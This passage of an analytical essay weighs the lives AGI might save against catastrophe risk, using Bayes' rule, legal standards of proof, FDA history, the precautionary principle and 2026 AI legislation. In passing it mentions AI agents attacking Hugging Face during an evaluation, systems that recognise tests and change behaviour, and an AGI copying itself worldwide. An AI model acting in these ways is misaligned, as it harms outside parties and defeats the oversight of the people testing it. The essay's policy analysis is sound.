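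Deming also takes extraordinary evidence to mean a very large number of observations. By that standard, it would take a million and one sightings of lead floating to outweigh a million of lead falling. This treats every observation as equally good, but one careful experiment can be better evidence than a thousand casual observations.

### Bayes' rule

A rule named after Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century clergyman, allows for both inexact matches and differences in quality:

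*posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio*

The prior odds are the odds that the claim is true before we see the new evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Kaplow (2024) notes that legal writers have paid only modest attention to likelihood ratios, which doctors and businesses use routinely.

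A claim with a 5% chance of being true has odds of 1 to 19. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 19 raises those odds to 19 to 19, or 50%. Reaching 95%, which is odds of 19 to 1, takes a ratio of 361. A medical test that detects 95% of sick people and wrongly flags 5% of healthy ones has a ratio of 19. One positive result would raise a 5% probability of illness to 50%, and a second, independent one would raise it to 95%.

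| Prior probability | Ratio needed to reach 50% | Ratio needed to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 999 | 18,981 |
| 1% | 99 | 1,881 |
| 5% | 19 | 361 |
| 20% | 4 | 76 |
| 50% | 1 | 19 |

An extraordinary claim has a low prior, and extraordinary evidence has a high likelihood ratio. If a witness who reports colours correctly 99% of the time says that the black ball came out of Laplace's urn, the chance that it did is only about one in 10,000. But strong evidence can look ordinary. Readers believe a newspaper's report of the winning lottery numbers, even though those numbers had one chance in millions, because the newspaper would be very unlikely to print those exact numbers if others had won.

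Much of the evidence about AGI is only somewhat more likely if the claim it supports is true than if it is false. AI-designed drugs have done well in early safety trials, but that would be unsurprising even if AGI went on to cure only a few diseases. If this result is twice as likely in a world where AGI ends most disease, it should raise a 5% belief that we live in that world to just under 10%. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face is similarly weak evidence that AGI will cause extinction. Such an attack is likely if AGI will one day kill everyone, but also fairly likely if engineers will fix the problem in time.

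### Earlier promises of cures

The record of earlier promises to cure disease is one source of a prior for the claim that AGI would end most disease. In 1969 a newspaper advertisement told President Nixon that he could cure cancer, and campaigners hoped for a cure by 1976. Nixon signed the National Cancer Act in 1971, but the age-adjusted American cancer death rate kept rising until 1991. By 2022 it had fallen by about a third from that peak, largely because fewer people smoked.

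When scientists announced a draft of the human genome in 2000, President Clinton predicted that it would revolutionise the treatment of "most, if not all, human diseases". Knowledge of the genome has since helped produce drugs for particular cancers and a gene-editing treatment for sickle-cell disease, which regulators first approved in 2023, but heart disease and stroke are still the world's two leading causes of death.

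Both promises came partly true, but much later than people had hoped. To estimate how far they should lower the prior, we can use Laplace's rule for judging chances from few cases. After *n* failures and no successes, the next attempt has a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of success. Two failures give 25%, and it would take 18 to bring the chance down to 5%. The rule is crude because it treats all attempts as alike, but it shows that two disappointments can't justify near-certainty that AGI will disappoint too.

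The record looks better if we start from technologies that did cut deaths. Smallpox killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century, and vaccination had eradicated it by 1980. The economists David Cutler and Grant Miller credited clean water with nearly half of the fall in deaths in large American cities in the early twentieth century, though a later reanalysis found a much smaller effect. Between 1938 and 1952, when sulfa drugs and then antibiotics came into use, American death rates from infectious disease fell by about 8% a year, almost three times as fast as in the preceding decades.

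These successes were mostly against infections, which have an outside cause that a drug can kill or a water filter can remove, whereas ageing has no such cause. Most of the successes also took a long time to reach everyone. Smallpox, for example, was declared eradicated 184 years after Edward Jenner's first vaccination.

Optimists can fairly reply that AGI would be more like the arrival of scientific medicine than like a single treatment. Scientific medicine ended most deaths from infection in rich countries over roughly a century. The prior therefore depends on the deadline. A prior of about 5% seems defensible for ending most disease within ten years of launch, while one above 50% could be reasonable if the deadline is a century.

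### Chains of premises

Another way to estimate a probability is to assign a chance to each step the claim depends on and multiply them. If AGI has a 60% chance of working, and there is then a 60% chance each that cures follow, that they arrive quickly and that they reach patients, the probability of all four is about 13%. A detailed story about how AGI will cure everyone can sound more convincing than a vague one, though every added step makes it less probable.

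Multiplying the probabilities can also mislead. Each figure should assume that the earlier steps have succeeded. An AGI able to find cures for most diseases would probably also be good at designing quick trials, so the later steps deserve higher figures than they would get alone. With 60% for the first step and 80% for each of the others, the combined probability is 31% instead of 13%. The list may also leave out other routes to the conclusion, and any claim can be made to look improbable by splitting it into enough steps.

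In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him about a 50% chance at each, and put his overall chance at 2%. Trump won the nomination, and Yudkowsky calls this kind of error the multiple-stage fallacy.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied the method to AI risk in a 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He assessed the claim that AI will take power from humanity by 2070, causing an existential catastrophe. He split the claim into six premises, gave each a probability between 40% and 95%, and multiplied them to get about 5%. He later raised his estimate to over 10%. The figure has the same weaknesses as a calculation about cures, and it is an estimate of lost power rather than deaths.

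### Which claim is the extraordinary one?

People who doubt the danger can also cite a record of failed predictions. The biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, and far fewer did. Humanity has also survived for about 300,000 years, but this survival record is weaker evidence than it seems, because no one could look back on a record that included human extinction, and because AGI did not exist during any of those years.

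Bengio thinks that people who say there is nothing to worry about are making the bold claim. He writes that nobody has a method for demonstrably controlling even current advanced systems. Given the stakes, he wants very strong evidence before anyone concludes that all is well, and he thinks many "no worry" arguments are intuitions without reasoning to support them. Some engineers reply that extinction is the wild claim, and that they will believe it when an AI built in a simulated world turns on its makers. By the same rule, they should not believe AGI will cure ageing until somebody demonstrates an AGI that does.

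Whether a claim about AGI needs extraordinary evidence usually depends on how confidently it is made. Under Bayes' rule, someone who starts at a 5% probability that AGI will kill everyone can reach 95% only with evidence 361 times as probable if AGI will kill everyone as if it won't. Moving from 5% down to Yann LeCun's figure of less than 0.01% takes evidence over 500 times as probable if AGI is safe as if it is not. Nobody has published evidence of either strength. A claim that the risk is around 5% or 10% needs far less support, and so does a claim that AGI has a modest chance of ending most disease.

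Bengio's appeal to the stakes is relevant to how much evidence we should want before we act, because the severity of extinction makes a mistake about it more serious. That severity doesn't make extinction more probable.

### Not knowing is not the same as being safe

In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen argued that nobody can foresee where a technology as radical as AI will lead, just as nobody could have foreseen the effects of the printing press, and that we should go ahead with it. Scott Alexander replied on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that Cowen was committing the "safe uncertainty fallacy", which is to reason that because a situation is completely uncertain, everything will be fine. He pointed out that if astronomers saw an enormous alien starship approaching Earth, we would have no idea what would happen, but we would not take that as a reason to relax.

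Alexander is right about the inference, but Cowen's position has a stronger form. If nobody can predict the effects of AGI, nobody can be confident of a catastrophe either, and great uncertainty doesn't make every possibility as likely as not. Most of the things we can't rule out never happen. Optimists can make a similar mistake in the other direction by arguing that, since nobody knows the limits of superintelligence, it will surely defeat ageing. Uncertainty should move all of these probabilities away from the extremes, but it gives us no reason to take either side of the argument as the default.

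### How much proof to require before acting

We often act on claims that we think are probably false. A homeowner buys fire insurance without believing that the house will burn down. Decision theory, the study of rational choice under uncertainty, explains this by comparing the costs of the two possible mistakes. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13 Kaplan, “Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process”* sets out the version that the law professor John Kaplan proposed for trials. A court should convict if the probability of guilt is above

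*1 / (1 + Dg/Di)*

where *Dg* is the harm of acquitting a guilty person and *Di* is the harm of convicting an innocent one. If the two are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, which is the civil standard. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Making a wrongful conviction ten times as bad raises the threshold to 91%, close to what judges mean by "beyond reasonable doubt".

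The same reasoning can lower the standard. Page (1983), in *On the Meaning of the Preponderance Test in Judicial Regulation*, imagines a drug that relieves nausea in pregnancy, a benefit worth $300 million, but may cause birth defects costing $1 billion. Keeping such drugs off the market is the better policy once the chance that they cause the defects exceeds 30% ($300 million divided by $1 billion), so a regulator could be right to block a drug it thinks is probably harmless.

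If AGI would prevent every death, a one-year delay has to lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.77 percentage points to save as many lives in expectation as it loses. A delay that halved the risk would meet that threshold whenever the risk was above about 1.5%, a probability far below any legal standard of proof. Unproven benefits count in the same way. Even a 5% chance that AGI would prevent every death means that a year's delay would lose about 3 million lives in expectation, so people who want a delay can't ignore possible cures merely because nobody has proved that they will come.

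Page also found a problem with asking whether a risk is "more likely than not" to be above the threshold. Suppose an official thinks there is a 90% chance that the optimists are right and the risk is 0.1%, and a 10% chance that the pessimists are right and it is 20%. She would say the risk is probably below the 1.5% threshold. But her average estimate is 2.1%, and the expected number of deaths depends on that average. When the possible harm is very large compared with the benefit, the "more likely than not" test tends to be too lax.

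A low threshold means that courts will block many harmless products. In Page's illustration, which applies the 30% standard to 1,000 cases of varying strength, courts would expect to block 340 harmless products and let 30 harmful ones through. Most precautions against AGI might likewise prove unnecessary, although that alone wouldn't make them mistakes.

Some philosophers resist setting standards of proof by weighing costs and benefits. Ross objects to Larry Laudan's suggestion of a criminal standard of around 65%. Laudan argued that Americans are more likely to become victims of violent reoffenders than of wrongful convictions. Ross replies that if crime got bad enough, the same logic would let the state imprison people on mere suspicion. He thinks a court should decide whether someone deserves punishment before it considers the consequences of punishing them. *Standards of Proof for Future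 Crimes and Decision Theory* (Jellema 2025) examines a case closer to AGI, in which a court restricts someone because of a crime they might commit. Some theorists would set that threshold by weighing costs and benefits too.

These worries are serious when a person's liberty is at stake, but much less so for a decision about when to launch a product. Kaplow observes that companies also have to set burdens of proof for product launches, as doctors do for treatments. Delaying AGI doesn't declare anyone guilty, so the closer legal comparison is a civil case about an accident, where, as the MIT OpenCourseWare notes point out, somebody has to bear the loss whatever the court decides. A criminal court can avoid punishing an innocent person by punishing no one, but a government deciding about AGI has no such harmless option, because people may die whether it waits or not.

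Another objection is that huge stakes can make any precaution look worthwhile, as in Pascal's wager, where an infinite reward outweighs even a tiny chance that God exists. Bengio answers that a 5% risk is not tiny and that losses need not be infinite to be unacceptable. That answer works at 5%, but it would not work for someone who puts the risk at one in a billion and justifies a delay by the astronomical number of future lives.

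Weighing errors also requires people to agree on how bad each error would be. Two people who disagree about whether future generations count could agree on all the evidence and still set different standards of proof.

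## Who should carry the burden of proof for AGI

The evidence about AGI is usually inconclusive, so who carries the burden of proof can determine what happens. If AGI would prevent every death, a one-year slowdown is worthwhile only if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than 0.77 percentage points. Suppose we know only that the reduction would be between zero and two points, with every value equally likely. The slowdown then has about a 62% chance of being worthwhile.

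Three rules for assigning the burden of proof have serious defenders. If the standard of proof is 75% confidence, neither side can meet it, so whoever has the burden loses. AGI waits if its builders must prove that an earlier launch is better, and it goes ahead if those who want a delay must prove that waiting is better. Under the third rule, nobody has the burden and the better expected outcome wins, so AGI waits, because the average fall of one point is just above the break-even.

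### Should the builders have to prove that AGI is safe?

The law often lets companies sell risky products and makes them pay for any damage. An opinion article on Common Dreams argues that this would not work for AGI. Insurance, bonds and compensation funds all depend on someone being able to pay for the harm afterwards, and nobody could pay for a catastrophe on the scale AGI might cause. The article cites a report that Anthropic plans to sell shares at a valuation near $2 trillion, which would come to about $240 for each person alive if all of it went to compensation. Governments therefore have to act beforehand, by licensing developers, requiring independent tests and keeping the power to stop them.

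The people at risk also haven't agreed to it, and those who say the risk is worth taking expect to profit. According to the same article, Anthropic's draft prospectus warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". That warning might protect the company if shareholders sue, but it doesn't protect anyone else. Regulators want trial results from drug companies instead of assurances partly because the companies have a profit motive, though that motive doesn't make their claims false. Developers also hold most of the evidence, including training records and failed safety tests, and courts sometimes place the burden of proof on the side with better access to the facts.

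For each patient, death from disease is just as irreversible, and patients did not choose it either. But humanity can't recover from extinction the way it can from a mistaken delay.

Another reply is that the people who warn of danger have interests too. James Czerniawski of the Consumer Choice Center, writing in The Blaze (2026), says that alarm about AI has become a route to celebrity and political influence, and that large companies can afford to comply with new rules more easily than small competitors. A Financial Times column, reprinted in The Irish Times as *‘I told you so’ will be too late*, mentions the suspicion that AI companies want a "cosy cartel" with regulators on their side, though it still favours slowing down. These suspicions weaken the argument from profit. Anthropic and OpenAI could make money both from AGI and from rules that keep rivals out, so their warnings need as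 much checking as their promises.

The most serious reply is that nobody can prove a completely new kind of system safe, so this burden would amount to a ban. Whether it would amount to a ban depends on the standard of proof. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers write a document, called a safety case, explaining why their systems are "safe enough", meaning that they pose no unacceptable risk. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A developer could make such an argument without showing that the risk is zero, but somebody would first have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

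Safety cases have a mixed record in other industries. Britain required them for offshore oil platforms after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. But in 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. An official review found the case was full of errors, largely because the people responsible for it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. An AI company that wants to launch its product could easily make the same mistake, so the burden of proof means little unless an independent body can reject the company's safety case.

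### Should the people who want a delay have to prove the danger?

The best argument for placing the burden of proof on those who want to delay AGI is that people also die while they wait for it. A rule that holds up AGI until its builders prove their case leaves those deaths out of the decision. Because the victims of delay are hard to identify, politicians have more reason to fear approving something harmful than blocking something useful. Requiring proof from those who want a delay would correct this bias.

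The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, called a proposed American ban on superintelligence "a profound mistake" because more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs and lower costs for families (ITIF, 2026).

Czerniawski adds that earlier warnings proved wrong. In 2019, when Amodei was OpenAI's research director, the company held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. The model looks primitive today. Czerniawski wants people who warn of catastrophe to say which decisions endangered anyone, what evidence shows it, and which safeguards would help. He takes the attack on Hugging Face seriously but considers it an engineering failure that developers can fix by isolating their tests and improving their monitoring.

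It is fair to ask for specifics, and a warning without them deserves less weight. But GPT-2 is a poor test of today's warnings. OpenAI was worried about spam, not extinction, and it released the full model nine months later, so the false alarm did very little harm. Czerniawski also says that companies should answer for concrete failures, but this works only if someone survives to investigate them.

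The argument from existing deaths also has a gap. Heart disease kills people, but the claim that AGI would stop it is a forecast and needs evidence like any other. ITIF says that advanced AI *could* accelerate medicine, while supporters of the ban say that it *could* kill everyone. Possibility alone can't settle whether the ban is right, since both sides can point to one, so we have to ask how likely each outcome is.

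### Should neither side have a special burden?

If people may die whichever option we choose, we could estimate both death tolls and pick the option with the lower one. Placing a special burden of proof on either side sometimes makes us choose the option we expect to be worse. Suppose the benefit of a one-year delay is equally likely to be anything from zero to 1.1 percentage points. On average, the delay then saves about 46 million lives and loses nearly 64 million. But the builders can be only about 70% confident that launching on time is better. If they had to be 75% confident, the launch would be delayed, with an expected net loss of 18 million lives.

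This rule relies on estimates that somebody has to supply. If nobody has to support their figures, the side with the boldest estimate tends to win. One side can claim 1,400 extra years of life for everyone, and the other can add trillions of future people to its count. Developers would also have little reason to publish unfavorable test results.

These are good reasons to make people produce evidence, but they don't show that one side should lose whenever the evidence is unclear. The law treats these as separate burdens, and a government deciding about AGI could do the same. Developers would have to disclose what they know about their systems, and campaigners for delay would have to explain how they would use the time. The government would then compare the expected outcomes, and a side that supplied nothing would get no credit for its claims. This keeps the strongest part of the argument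 against developers, that they hold the evidence and have a motive to slant it. It doesn't settle whether anyone may impose such a risk on people who haven't consented, even when the expected outcome is good.

### What happened when drug makers had to prove their case

Medicine has the longest experience of placing the burden of proof on the seller. After a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 Americans in 1937, Congress required companies to show that a new drug was safe. The drug could go on sale unless the FDA objected within 60 days.

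In September 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that was already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, had no proof that it was dangerous, but she kept rejecting the application as incomplete until late 1961, when doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to babies born with missing or shortened limbs. Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide. In the United States, fewer than 20 known cases came from pills the company gave out before approval. If Kelsey had been required to prove the danger, thalidomide would have gone on sale.

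Congress passed a stricter law in 1962 that requires companies to show in well-controlled studies that a drug works and bars them from selling it until the FDA approves it. Thalidomide would have met the effectiveness requirement, because it worked as a sedative. Kelsey had stopped it under the old safety rule, so her success is weak evidence for the effectiveness rule.

Better evidence came from older drugs. The FDA reviewed about 3,400 that it had allowed onto the market between 1938 and 1962 and found nearly a third ineffective. A useless drug can seriously harm a patient who takes it instead of one that works.

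Controlled trials have also exposed drugs that doctors wrongly believed were saving lives. In the 1980s, doctors gave encainide and flecainide to people who had survived heart attacks, because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats that often come before sudden death. In a placebo-controlled trial published in 1991, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo. This case shows the risk of shortening trials by measuring surrogate endpoints, such as heart rhythm, as some supporters of AGI hope to do.

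The requirement also had drawbacks. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs fell from about 40 a year before the 1962 law to about 16 a year after it. He found little evidence that the new drugs were more effective on average. He concluded that patients lost much more from missing good drugs than they gained from avoiding bad ones, and estimated their net loss as equivalent to a 5–10% tax on their medicines.

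Peltzman probably attributed too much of the decline in new drugs to the law. The decline had begun before 1962, and it happened in other countries too. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain, where the rules were looser. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. That suggests the American rules roughly doubled the cost of developing a drug, and that something else, perhaps a shortage of easy discoveries, caused the rest of the decline.

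William Wardell, a pharmacologist who studied this "drug lag" in the 1970s, showed that British patients often got new medicines years before Americans did. One was the heart drug practolol, which he thought could save thousands of American lives a year. British doctors then found that it damaged the eyes and abdominal lining of some patients, and its maker withdrew it from general use in 1975. Other drugs of the same type did save lives after heart attacks, so Americans lost something by waiting. But someone counting practolol's expected benefits in 1973 could easily have missed the harm.

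In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, which made approvals faster. Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that patients gained between 140,000 and 310,000 life-years from getting drugs sooner, and lost at most 56,000 from drugs that companies later withdrew as unsafe. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found more safety problems among drugs that the FDA approved just before its new deadlines, although the FDA disputed their data.

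The 1992 reform sped up review but left the burden of proof on companies, which still had to run the trials. It is therefore a good argument for hiring more AI evaluators, but a weak one for making regulators prove that AI is dangerous.

Some of the remaining harm comes from using the same standard of proof for every disease. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated that trials of drugs for advanced pancreatic cancer should be allowed about a 25% chance of passing a useless drug, instead of the usual 2.5%, because the patients have so little to lose. A regulator can lower the standard for such diseases and still leave the burden of proof on the company.

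The Common Dreams article says that licensing made the drug, aviation and nuclear industries safer without destroying them. That seems right for drugs, but few of Peltzman's critics would deny that the rules delayed some good medicine, and they mostly dispute how much.

### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

Drug trials start with a few dozen volunteers, so if a drug turns out to be poisonous, most people never take it. Nobody can run a small trial of an event that might kill everyone, and there would be no control group because the whole population would be exposed.

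Developers can still study weaker models and isolated copies of strong ones, much as drug companies test drugs on animals. Animal tests can mislead, though. Rats and mice, for example, tolerate thalidomide far better than people do. AI tests have an extra problem because some systems recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour.

Mistakes with drugs are also easier to reverse. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after approval, when a trial confirmed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. David Graham, an FDA scientist, estimated that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Merck could prevent more cases by taking the pills off the market, but it might be impossible to withdraw an AGI that had copied itself onto computers around the world.

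AGI also differs from drugs in when and where it can do harm. The FDA mainly guards against harm to people who take a drug, whereas OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, before anyone had bought the system. A check before such evaluations would most closely resemble the permission that American companies need before they first give a drug to humans. A country can also protect its own patients by refusing to approve a drug, even if its neighbours approve it, but refusing to approve an AGI would not protect them from one launched abroad.

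The differences so far all favour more caution with AGI than with drugs, but another favours less. A slow AGI regulator might delay hundreds of cures at once, whereas a drug regulator delays one medicine at a time, so the losses Peltzman described could be far larger.

### The precautionary principle and its rival

The mild form of the precautionary principle, in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, holds that when serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures to prevent it. Few people object to this version, and it doesn't assign the burden of proof to anyone. In 1998, a group of scientists and campaigners meeting at Wingspread, Wisconsin, went further and placed the burden on whoever proposes a risky activity.

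The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2005), in *Laws of Fear*, argues that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every option, because regulation and inaction also carry risks, as the drug lag shows. If launching AGI might kill people and delaying it might also kill people, the principle rules out both. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to favor one option only because people overlook some of the risks, especially familiar ones. For example, many people can picture a hostile AI more vividly than the stroke deaths that would continue during a year's delay.

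Sunstein's objection defeats the strong form as a general rule, but a narrower rule could survive it. He accepts special precautions against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, provided we also count what we lose by taking them.

Adapting conditions from John Rawls, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2006) argues in *A Core Precautionary Principle* that it makes sense to focus on avoiding the worst outcome when we have no reliable probabilities, when the worst outcome is both realistic and unacceptable, and when we care little about the gains we would give up. AGI seems to meet the first condition, and many experts think it meets the second. Whether it meets the third depends on how long the delay is and who is waiting. A one-year delay would be much worse for the dying than for the young, and a permanent ban would deprive almost everyone of the chance of a much longer life.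 Gardiner's conditions therefore support a short delay much better than a permanent ban.

Max More, a philosopher who supports using technology to extend human life and abilities, proposed the proactionary principle in 2004 as a replacement for the precautionary principle. Under his principle, governments should protect the freedom to innovate, count the opportunities lost through restrictions, and treat technological risks on the same basis as natural ones. People who want restrictions bear the burden of proof.

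More's demand for equal treatment is a good answer to the bias Sunstein describes, but it is hard to reconcile with More's own rule about the burden of proof. If a death from AI counts the same as a death from cancer, it isn't clear why only one side should have to prove its case. More also relies on people learning from and correcting their mistakes, which is how most technologies became safer. That approach is useful for self-driving taxis but offers very little guidance about a mistake that nobody survives.

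### Who has the burden now

The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 puts the burden of proof on builders more clearly than any other campaign. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, organised it. The statement calls for a prohibition on building superintelligence, to be lifted only when there is a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do it safely and keep the system under control, and when the public strongly supports going ahead. More than 50,000 people signed it, including five Nobel laureates, according to the Center for AI Safety.

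The required consensus is a very high standard. Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun have looked at much of the same evidence and reached opposite conclusions, so a few determined sceptics could keep the prohibition in place even if a system were safe. Under the statement, nobody has to show that the delay is worth what patients lose.

The institute's polling found that 64% of Americans thought superintelligence should not be developed until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), two of whom work for the institute, say in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that a Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborates this. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, thezvi reports that only 5% supported the status quo. Americans seem to want the builders to carry the burden of proof, by a wide margin, but they might answer differently if they were told that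 a delay could postpone cures.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes further than the statement, because no evidence would lift its ban on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version the next day. For AI below superintelligence, the bill puts the burden of proof on developers. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, it would pause work on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations until a new federal department had enough staff and had written safety rules. Companies would then need authorisation to develop such systems and approval to deploy them, as Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* explains. During the pause, nobody could fine-tune a covered model, so a drug company could not adapt one to its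 own data.

Whether the bill would also ban AGI depends on how it defines superintelligence. An early summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, which would include AGI. The version they introduced three weeks later covers AI that surpasses humans across most fields, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. An AGI that only equalled skilled humans might not meet the first part of that definition but still meet the second.

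The bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), and both versions were still in committee in early November. Then the Democrats won both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives them at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January. The sponsors would have to reintroduce the bill, since unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends. President Trump, who has resisted stricter oversight, could also veto it. Overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted.

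Some Democrats have moved towards a ban. Common Dreams' *Warning AI 'Could Mean the Demise of Humanity,' El-Sayed Backs Development Pause* reports that Abdul El-Sayed, an epidemiologist running for the Senate in Michigan, first proposed an AI regulator modelled on the FDA. In September he decided this was not enough and backed a pause.

Other proposals would require developers to produce evidence but not to win approval. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting and to require audits when AI systems help build their successors. A business group, the Leadership Now Project, wants the government to be able to halt the deployment of models that pose a catastrophic risk. Under that plan, companies could deploy a model unless officials found a reason to stop them, much as drug companies could sell new drugs before 1962.

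For now, federal policy leaves the burden of proof largely with those who want restrictions. The Standard reports that Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models. On 29 September, six AI and chip companies signed an accord at the White House covering internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company could still launch a system it had not shown to be safe.

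OpenAI has accepted more of the burden in principle. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the day before the accord, says developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" but says they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. According to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Sam Altman had already said that the company prepares safety cases before major runs and that pacing does not mean stopping.

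By November, OpenAI said it was requiring stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees and another before its public release. But the reviewers it names are OpenAI's own safety group and a committee of its foundation's board, an arrangement that is unlikely to persuade many people, just as few would be persuaded by a drug company that approved its own trials.

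OpenAI's latest proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, would require the company and its competitors to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. It suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. It also suggests that the first test should be whether people can monitor the model's reasoning and actions. It doesn't specify where the thresholds should be or who would judge the evidence.

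National rules also do little if rival countries ignore them. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, objects that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Roussel and colleagues answer with a game-theory model of two states that can each race or pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe in the model, and pausing is the safest choice. If both governments think a catastrophe would be bad enough compared with the prize for winning, each does better by pausing. If they are less worried, both race, especially when they are nearly level.

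The model is simple, and Roussel and colleagues concede that the conditions for a stable pause currently look limited. But it shows why the evidence has to persuade more than one government. If only American officials believed a safety case or a warning, the other side would remain free to race.

### What each side should show

A person who says that AGI will save lives should show:

- what the lives are compared with: no AGI, a later AGI, or narrower AI
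- which causes of death the new treatments would postpone, and by how many years
- why testing would take less time than it does now, with results from patients where possible
- who would pay for the treatments and deliver them in poor countries
- what probability of catastrophe the estimate assumes, and what test result would justify postponing the launch

A person who says that delay is worth its cost should show:

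- how a catastrophe would kill people, and how likely it is over a stated period
- what researchers would do with the extra time, and by how many percentage points that would lower the risk
- how outsiders could check that a system had become safer, even if it can recognise tests
- what would stop a less careful company or country from launching first
- how many life-years patients would lose by waiting, and what evidence would end the delay
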